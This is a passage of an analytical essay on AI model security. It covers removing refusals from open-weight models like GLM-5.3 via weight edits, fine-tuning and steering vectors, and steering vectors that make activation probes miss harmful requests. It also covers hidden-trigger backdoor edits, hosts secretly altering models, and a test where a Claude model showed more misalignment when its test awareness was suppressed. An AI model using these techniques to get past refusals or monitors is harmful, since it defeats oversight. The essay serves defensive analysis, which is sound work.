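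CAISI found a larger difference in its own September tests. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on the first benchmark, where the best US score was 100%, and 9.4% on another, where the best US score was 44.4%. According to Vonk, CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits. CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with the highest US score rather than with Mythos Preview. It put GLM-5.3 about four months behind on a combined measure but still called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date".

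In a third test, the security firm Irregular gave the model 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Completing a scenario once doesn't make the model reliable, but an attacker who can run it privately can retry after many failures.

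### Whether harm has followed

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued on 6 October 2026 that the warnings had been exaggerated. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month and that there was "little public evidence" that much had changed. He added that even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with more security incidents but no sudden collapse.

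In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) returned to this argument on 30 October, after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws. He largely stood by it but said he was "nervous", and conceded that "fine" might understate the expensive and disruptive work ahead. He still thought that finding a flaw is only one step in causing harm. For example, the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 in an experiment to build a website that could steal files from visitors using Firefox, but a real attacker would also have had to get people to visit it.

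Lambert's observation is useful evidence against the most alarming predictions, which implied quick, obvious damage, but it is weaker evidence that little misuse is taking place. The provider of a hosted model may find misuse in its logs and publish a report. Nobody has such logs for a model on a private machine, and victims rarely learn which software an attacker used. A month is also a short time for an attacker to find a target and break in, and for the victim to notice.

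The October disclosures are equally hard to interpret. Defenders also used AI to look for flaws and could use hosted models, so a rise in reported flaws doesn't show that open models were responsible. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders.

### Features that let customers in

Hosted models give attackers fewer ways to reach their internals. The most direct is a feature that lets customers steer activations. Korznikov and colleagues used such a feature on a real service to generate a scam email. They tested their more general attack, which averages random vectors, only on open models, but a service that accepted arbitrary vectors would give an attacker everything needed to run it.

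A provider could offer a fixed list of features instead of arbitrary vectors, and limit their strength. This would stop the averaging attack, but most of the features that Korznikov and colleagues tested made the model answer at least one harmful request, so removing the dangerous ones would leave few to offer. Checking the finished replies seems more promising, since an output filter can catch a harmful reply regardless of which feature caused it.

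Some serving software also accepts input vectors in place of text. A filter that reads prompts can't read these, so the provider has to check the reply or the model's activations. If the model is open, an attacker can optimise the vectors on a downloaded copy and then send them to the host. Schwinn and colleagues demonstrated the optimisation on models they ran themselves. The attack would plausibly also work on someone else's service if the host runs the same weights and accepts such vectors from customers.

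Fine-tuning services give customers more limited write access to the weights. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them but keeps the weights. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, training on data that was one-tenth harmful removed most of a model's refusals. They controlled the training themselves, but a service that ran the same training on the same examples would produce much the same model.

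The provider can screen the fine-tuning examples, but screening would miss some that weaken refusal. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on code that contained no harmful requests, and this could weaken refusal even when the code was secure, so an honest customer could do so by accident. It is safer to test the tuned copy before the customer gets access and to keep monitoring it afterwards. The provider can do both because the copy never leaves its machines.

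Outside researchers may get access to a model's activations to study or audit it. With read-only access, they can compute a refusal direction but can't delete it. They might still use the direction to write better prompts, because a prompt can sometimes suppress the refusal signal and they could see whether each attempt weakened it. This is possible in principle with a hosted model, which is a reason to log researchers' queries and limit how many they can make.

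### Staff, machines and theft

An insider who can replace a service's weights could make any of the edits described earlier, including Yin and colleagues' edit with a hidden trigger. Their experiment shows that such an edit works and is hard to detect, but it doesn't show that anyone has made one inside a company. To reduce the risk, the provider can require two people to approve each change, and can regularly compare the fingerprint of the weights in use with a signed record. The comparison fails if the insider can also change the record.

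A cloud operator's position is similar, except that the provider has no authority over the operator's staff. Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a machine has to decrypt them to compute with them. Some processors keep the decrypted copy in a protected area of memory, so the provider has to trust the processor's maker instead of the cloud operator. An attacker who runs programs on the same machine might also change weights without write permission by causing faults in the memory hardware.

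Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list a breach that affected several well-known customers of a company that hosts models. A breach can expose customers' text or passwords without giving the intruder any control over a model, so this case isn't an example of an activation-level attack. But an intruder who reached the serving machines would have much the same access as the operator.

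### Hosts that change the model

Many companies host open models that they didn't develop, and customers usually have to trust the host to run the published version. Some hosts openly offer modified versions. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in September 2026 that a start-up was offering a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. According to the company, the edit preserved the model's reasoning and programming abilities, and the service still wouldn't produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. A customer of such a host gets many of the benefits of write access without the hardware or skill to make the edit.

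When a model is hosted, the host can keep logs and close accounts, and a court or regulator can make demands of it, which isn't possible with thousands of anonymous downloaders. But the same report notes that the US government's voluntary framework for testing new models doesn't cover open ones, and that no federal policy requires developers to include specific safeguards.

A host could also alter a model without telling its customers. It might remove refusals to attract business, add a steering vector that favours a product, or substitute a smaller model to save money. Wang and Shu's experiment shows that secret steering can work, but not that any host has done it. Nanos and colleagues mention a related breach of trust. An investigation found that several hosts kept customer data despite promising not to, and a service that forwards requests to many hosts removed 125 of the affected offerings.

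### Checking which model a host is running

A customer can't use the signature on a published model file to check which file a host has loaded. If the model is open, the customer can run the published version and compare its behaviour with the host's.

Crude changes to a hosted model are easy to detect. Suppose a customer sends ten clearly harmful requests to a host that claims to run the original GLM-5.3. If the original refuses 90% of such requests, the chance that it refuses three or fewer is about 1 in 110,000. A copy that refuses 12% would refuse three or fewer about 98% of the time. So ten requests are enough to tell the two apart, as long as the host hasn't added or removed a separate filter.

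Subtle changes take much more work to detect. Yin and colleagues' triggered edit raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.4% to 2.3% when the trigger was absent. A customer would need to send about 3,500 requests to each version for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, and even a clear difference wouldn't show what the trigger is.

Comparing token probabilities takes far fewer requests, if the host provides them. Suppose the published model gives a probability of 0.92 to "I" as the first word of a reply, the start of a refusal, and 0.03 to "Sure". If the host's figures are 0.10 and 0.80, something has changed, though the comparison may not show why. Smaller differences are harder to interpret, because hosts often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, and different hardware rounds numbers differently.

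A dishonest host that recognises the test prompts can also pass the test by sending those prompts to the published model and everything else to the altered one. Customers can make this harder by testing with prompts that look like their normal traffic, but they can't rule it out from the outside.

Another approach uses a processor that can sign a statement identifying the software and weights it has loaded. The customer can compare the fingerprint in that statement with the published one, but has to trust the processor's maker and needs some assurance that the replies come from that machine. The method is less informative for a closed model, because a fingerprint is of little use unless someone independent has tested the weights it identifies. Customers of closed models can save the answers to a fixed set of prompts and run the same prompts again later, but this can't distinguish tampering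 from an ordinary update.

A provider can't change or withdraw a copy of a model that someone else runs. AISI counts this among the benefits of open weights.

### Reading activations to catch misuse

A host can also use its access to internals for defence. The usual tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

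p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = w·h + b

In the two-number example used for the refusal direction, harmful requests averaged 6 on the first number and harmless ones averaged 2. A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −4 gives the harmful activation (6, 4) a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88. The harmless activation (3, 2) gets a score of −1 and a probability of 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the host flags only the harmful request. It can then block the reply, send the conversation to a slower check or add a warning to the account's record.

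Probes add very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. A model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations per token. A linear probe on activations of 8,192 numbers would add about 16,000 operations, or roughly one ten-millionth of that. A separate classifier with 8 billion parameters would add about 16 billion, or 11%.

False alarms are the harder problem, since nearly all conversations are harmless. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations seek help with something dangerous, and a probe flags 95% of these and 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would then flag 95 harmful conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 50 would be correct. Blocking every flagged conversation would annoy many customers.

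The host can block fewer harmless conversations by using the probe only to choose which conversations a larger classifier should examine. If that classifier confirms 90% of the harmful conversations the probe flags and clears 99% of the false alarms, the system catches about 86 harmful conversations and blocks 50 harmless ones. The larger classifier processes only about 0.5% of the traffic. These figures are invented, but they show how a probe that takes little compute can be useful even when most of its warnings are wrong.

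Probes are already in commercial use. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) refers to reports that Google deployed them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, though Mitra has since said that the paper's own experimental results are unsupported. In Zou and colleagues' tests, a probe stopped most of the attacks that worked without it, but attackers can optimise inputs to fool a probe.

That kind of attack is much harder on a closed hosted model. The attacker can't compute gradients and sees only whether the service answered. Each failed attempt also gives the provider a reason to suspend the account, and the provider can replace the probe without announcing it. A host that runs an open model has less of an advantage because the attacker can practise on a downloaded copy, but the host can still keep its probe's weights secret.

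A customer's steering vector can make a host's probe miss harmful activations if the probe reads them after the vector is added. For example, the vector (−4, 0) moves the harmful activation (6, 4) to (2, 4), which lowers its score from 2 to −2 and its probability from 0.88 to 0.12, so the probe misses it. The host could instead read an earlier layer, or process the text again without the vector. The second pass takes more computation but gives the probe the activations it would read without steering. Fine-tuning can also move the activations a probe depends on, so a provider should retest the probe on every tuned copy.

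Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without probes, request filters or account monitoring. A probe is a small, separate set of numbers that the serving software has to run and act on. The model's replies don't depend on it, so removing it requires no change to the model and no knowledge of how the probe works. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Of these protections, only the training changes the weights, and Anthropic's edit shows that most of its effect can be removed.

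A company that runs a downloaded model for its own staff can still add a probe. Its employees can't remove the probe unless they control the server, so for them the model is effectively hosted.

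## Whether internal access is a security boundary of its own

A company's employees may all use the same downloaded model, but only the person who runs the server can change its activations. Whether rules about such access amount to a *security boundary* depends on the term's definition, which is fairly precise in the software industry.

Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* defines a security boundary as a line that separates the code and data of more trusted parts of a system from those of less trusted ones. One example is the line between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each boundary has a stated goal, usually that a less trusted party can neither read nor tamper with what the boundary protects. If a flaw defeats that goal and is serious enough, Microsoft intends to release a security update. A component doesn't count as a boundary unless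 Microsoft has named it as one.

The same barrier can be a security boundary against one party and not against another. Microsoft expects Windows to stop ordinary programs from tampering with its main kernel, but not to stop administrators, who can already switch off security features and uninstall updates. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* gives a smaller example. Before an action that requires an administrator's authority, Windows asks ordinary users for an administrator's password but asks administrators only for confirmation. Microsoft doesn't count a way around that confirmation as a vulnerability, since the administrator could have clicked "yes".

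For a language model, a boundary of this kind would require the provider to state who may read or write which internals, enforce those rules, and treat unauthorised access as a flaw even when it leads to no harmful reply. Getting a harmful reply through a clever prompt wouldn't cross this boundary, because the prompt gives the user no access to the internals.

### The case for guarding internals separately

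Write access to a model's activations lets an attacker do things that text can't. Mishra and colleagues proved that steering almost surely puts a model into states that no prompt can produce. In their tests, steering also broke a model with latent adversarial training that had resisted a simple text attack. But human testers got past most refusals of a similarly trained model with text prompts, so the gap between text and write access is probably real but smaller than that comparison suggests.

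Trained refusals also rarely survive when someone can freely modify a model's internals. A weight edit removed most refusals even from GLM-5.3, a 2026 model. Defences such as INSEP, which resist many edits, did almost nothing against fine-tuning. A provider that gives someone unrestricted write access should therefore assume that person can turn refusals off.

A provider can grant write access to a model's activations without giving out the weights, so a rule about protecting the weights doesn't cover all write access. Steering services and serving software that accepts input vectors both let customers change activations while the weights stay on the provider's machines. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe a much broader version, *de facto white-box access*, in which outsiders could run any analysis they liked on a model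 through an interface but couldn't copy its parameters. The nearest existing example they gave was OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5, and they considered the design of a more flexible interface an open research problem.

A provider can also log this kind of access and withdraw it, which isn't possible once someone has a copy of the weights. The log may be hard to interpret, because a vector's purpose can't be read from the vector itself. One of the features that weakened Llama 3.1 8B's refusals was labeled "brand identity". Still, an investigator could use the log to rerun a suspicious request with and without the vector and compare the replies.

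These arguments all concern write access. The main argument for restricting read access is that activations can reveal other things the provider wants to protect, such as a user's prompt (to someone who has the weights) and sometimes the weights. Casper and colleagues think sharing a small subset of a model's weights with auditors would pose little risk. But they warn sharing the products of weights and the activations that feed into them may let someone reconstruct the weights.

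The arithmetic is simple. Let W be the matrix through which an MLP writes to the residual stream, t the vector that goes into it, and y the vector that comes out, so that y = Wt. Someone who records t and y for many tokens can put the inputs side by side in a matrix T and the outputs in a matrix Y. Then

Y = WT, and therefore W = YT⁻¹

as long as T has an inverse. Suppose the input (1, 0) gives the output (2, 0), and the input (1, 1) gives (3, 3). The first pair shows that the first column of W is (2, 0). Subtracting it from (3, 3) gives the second column, (1, 3). A matrix with 10,000 inputs would take at least 10,000 such pairs, which a few long documents could supply, though rounding would make the result less exact. A reader who sees only one side of the matrix can't solve for it this way. So it matters which activations an interface returns, as well as how many.

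### Objections and replies

Anyone who holds a model's weights can compute and change all of its activations. If the model is closed and customers exchange only text with it, protecting the weights is nearly enough, and a separate rule for activations would add little security. Only people with access to the serving machines could reach the activations, and good weight security should already cover those people.

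Anyone who holds the weights can access the activations, but a customer with steering access can reach activations without holding the weights. Protecting the weights can even require limits on reading activations, as the matrix example shows. Weight security is also mostly about secrecy, while an insider can add a steering vector to a live service without stealing anything. The company would need a control against tampering as well as one against theft.

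Someone who controls a machine also does not have to control everything on it. Microsoft's exemption for administrators applies only to the ordinary Windows kernel. In October 2024 it added protected areas of memory to its list of security boundaries, and code running outside them is not supposed to read or alter their contents. A model provider that keeps its weights in similar protected memory could set a security boundary between the weights and the people who run the machines.

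Another objection is that text prompts often achieve the same thing, so an attacker often has little reason to bother with activations. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, describes a pilot test in which researchers asked AI models to help prepare terrorist activity. Almost a third of the responses contained meaningful help despite the models' guardrails. A simple cover story was also often enough to get past GLM-5.3's refusals.

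This is a good argument against spending heavily on internals while prompts remain easy to exploit. It weakens as a provider's other defences improve, because filters that stop many harmful prompts can't read an injected vector. Internal access differs most from prompting when an attack affects other people. A prompt, even a perfect jailbreak, normally influences only the conversations that contain it, whereas a change to shared weights or a shared cache can alter the replies that other users get.

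The third objection is that a refusal is just a developer's preference about what the model should say, so overriding it is no more a security breach than clicking through a confirmation prompt. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) removed refusals from 24 open models. They argue that safety training doesn't distinguish between subjects or levels of potential harm, so it gets in the way of security professionals who have permission to attack the systems they are testing. They also report that standard methods can remove refusals in a single domain.

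The objection seems right about refusals. A boundary needs a policy that someone can state and test, and a model that refuses a request in one wording but answers it in another isn't enforcing such a policy. Refusals are closer to what Microsoft calls defence-in-depth features, which make attacks harder but have known limits. Microsoft doesn't fix bypasses of these features by default, because an attacker normally has to break through a real boundary as well. Model providers shouldn't adopt that default, since a harmful answer may be all the attacker wants. The US standards agency NIST is stricter. Its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), counts safety training among the technical restrictions that a system's owner imposes, and treats deliberately getting around them as a form of attack called *misuse enablement*.

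Access to a model's internals could be a security boundary even if refusals are not. The boundary would restrict who may read or change them, much as a bank controls who can edit its records whether or not every entry is correct. A provider could give a security firm a version of a model without refusals and still treat it as a serious flaw if another customer gained the same access.

### A service that sells steering

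Korznikov and colleagues produced their scam email on a public service that lets customers steer a model with named features. They used the write access the service offers, so by Microsoft's definition they didn't cross a boundary, even if the service's rules forbid scam emails. A provider that sells steering in effect also sells some ability to weaken refusals, so it needs an output filter that the customer's vector can't influence.

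In this case, the boundary is between customers. Steering changes the keys and values that the model stores for each token. If the service saves them for a shared prompt opening and reuses them for someone else, one customer's vector can affect another customer's replies. Windows Server containers pose a similar problem because they keep applications apart but share one kernel. Microsoft warns against using them where tenants may be hostile to one another and recommends a more isolated kind of container. A steering service could keep a separate cache for each customer, though this would take more memory and computation. It could then test the separation by checking that a second customer's unsteered request gets the same reply whatever the first customer did, apart from ordinary randomness.

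Reading activations and changing them call for different limits. A customer can steer with named features without seeing any activations, so the provider can sell steering without read access. A bad steering vector does its harm within a single request, and the provider can check each reply. The risk from reading builds up, because every activation a customer records adds to what they know about the weights. Limiting the total amount they can read and which layers they can read from reduces this risk more than a per-request limit, which does little. If the model's weights are public, there is no point in limiting reads to hide them, but customers still need protection from one another.

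### An auditor who needs activations

Outside auditors have a good reason to access a model's internals, though most customers shouldn't. When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, voluntary audits of private models had, as far as the public knew, mostly relied on sending prompts and studying the replies. Their main objection is that a finite number of prompts can reveal failures but can't, without further assumptions, rule out others. Auditors limited to prompts also can't tell whether a safe reply means that the model refused or that a separate filter blocked its answer. Only the model's own refusal would still offer protection if someone stole the weights.

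They illustrate the value of activations with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might suspect that a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only send prompts has to collect examples and look for a pattern, but access to activations also makes it possible to train a probe to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If no probe could tell them apart, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to users' politics.

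The example works better in principle than in practice. If users state their politics in the prompt, some layer will almost certainly carry that information, but finding it wouldn't show that the model uses it. To test that, the auditor would have to remove or change the information inside the model and see whether the answers change, which requires write access. Activation attacks and fine-tuning also require write access, and Casper and colleagues want auditors to be able to do both.

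Che and colleagues later defended such tests with a principle from safety engineering that critical systems should be tested under stresses at least as extreme as those expected in use. Their results support the principle for hidden knowledge, since an auditor with only prompts would have badly underestimated how much knowledge some of their unlearned models retained. If a closed model fails under tampering, though, the risk comes mainly from theft, insiders and any write access the provider sells, not from ordinary users.

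*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious. It argues that access to a model's replies is the minimum for an informative audit and has several advantages: the results reflect how the system would behave in practice, the same tests work on any model regardless of design, and auditors avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues, who propose deeper access where people want greater scrutiny. They also want every audit to state what access the auditors had, so that readers don't mistake a few weeks of prompting for an examination of the model itself.

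Casper and colleagues propose several ways to limit leaks:

- The auditor develops a test on a mock version of the model, then submits it for the developer to run on the real one.
- The auditor works at the developer's offices in a secure research environment. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites.
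- Contracts and laws impose confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

They argue that such measures could bring the risk close to what a developer already accepts from its own employees. Employees may even pose the greater risk, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

An auditor's read access to a model's internals is harder to contain than write access. Changes to an isolated copy of the model affect nobody else, and the developer can delete the copy afterwards. But an auditor who leaves with recorded activations can analyse them for years. A sensible rule would therefore give auditors broad freedom to alter a private copy while limiting what they can take away. The developer could run the auditor's probe on its own machines and return only the scores. The auditor would then need to check that the developer had run the right test on the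 right model, which would be easier in a secure room on site.

Evaluators have used internal access since then, but mostly where they already had it. Che and colleagues tampered with open models, and Anthropic edited GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. Mishra and colleagues report that Anthropic found almost no unsafe responses from a closed Claude model in standard tests, but saw more when it steered the model to suppress its awareness of being tested. With one steering vector, the misalignment rate in a trial was 8%. This is close to the kind of test Casper and colleagues had in mind, since prompts alone might have missed the problem. But steering can weaken a model's safety for unrelated reasons, as the experiments with random vectors showed, so the increase doesn't prove that the model had behaved well only because it recognised the tests. Anthropic also ran the test on its own model,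 so none of these cases required a company to open a closed model's internals to an outsider, which is the part of the proposal that needs a security boundary.

### A model on someone else's machine

No boundary separates someone who has downloaded a model from its internals. They are like a Windows administrator, except that they can also copy the whole system and work on it offline. A licence may forbid them to remove refusals, but it doesn't stop them from editing the file. It is also no longer useful to distinguish between read and write access, because the same file gives them both.

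The release decision is therefore a developer's last chance to enforce a rule. A CTC Sentinel article argues that users can probably remove the guardrails of every open-weight model, so releasing one could be catastrophically irreversible. It recommends testing, before release, how well a model resists abliteration. That test is useful if developers treat the result as a measure of how long the guardrails would take to remove. Hardening protects a model better against casual editing, but if a developer considers the unhardened version too dangerous to release, a good score doesn't justify releasing the hardened one. The decision has to rest mainly on what the model can do without refusals.

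Downloading a model removes only the boundary between the model and whoever holds the file. A company that serves the model to its employees can still restrict their access, and a signed file still protects a downloader against tampering by strangers.

### What security frameworks cover

Current frameworks describe attacks on weights more clearly than attacks on activations. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. In the July 2026 version, the entry "Manipulate AI Model" covers changes to a model's weights, architecture or the software that builds its prompts. "Full AI Model Access" means complete knowledge of the architecture and parameters. "LLM Jailbreak" includes prompts, weight edits and the removal of safety mechanisms.

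None of these three entries lists changing activations during a run as a separate technique. A steering vector saved in the model file would count as a change to the weights or architecture, but a vector that a customer sends with a request doesn't fit as easily. MITRE cites Arditi and colleagues' paper under jailbreaks and describes the method as fine-tuning to reduce refusals, although deleting a direction requires no fine-tuning. A defender who relied on that description might look for signs of training and miss the edit. The part on prompt-building software, new in July 2026, covers attacks that alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights, and the same reasoning would support an entry for activations.

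NIST lists four capabilities that an attacker on a generative model may have: controlling some of the training data, sending queries, altering documents that the model will read, and controlling the model itself. NIST describes control of the model as the ability to modify its parameters, for instance through a fine-tuning service or open weights. A customer of a steering service doesn't modify any parameters but can do far more than someone who sends ordinary queries. Steering is probably closest to a very permissive form of query access, which in NIST's description includes settings such as temperature, which controls how random the replies are. NIST suggests limiting these settings to make some attacks harder but warns that this can also limit legitimate uses. A steering service sells access to this kind of setting, so limiting it would restrict the product itself.

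NIST classifies attackers by their knowledge as well as their capabilities, and the knowledge categories are closer to the distinction between reading and writing. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of a system, including its weights, while a gray-box attacker has partial knowledge. Someone who can read activations but not weights would be a gray-box attacker. NIST also notes that queries alone can leak part of a model. Researchers used them to recover, up to certain symmetries, the matrix that produces the token scores in some commercial models. Reading activations should make that kind of extraction easier, which is another reason not to treat it as harmless.

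RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights and the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI focus mainly on protecting weights from theft and unauthorised access. Many of the same measures, such as restricting who can reach the serving machines, also protect activations from intruders. But they don't determine what an authorised customer or auditor may do. A provider could keep its weights secret and still let one customer's steering vector affect another customer's replies.
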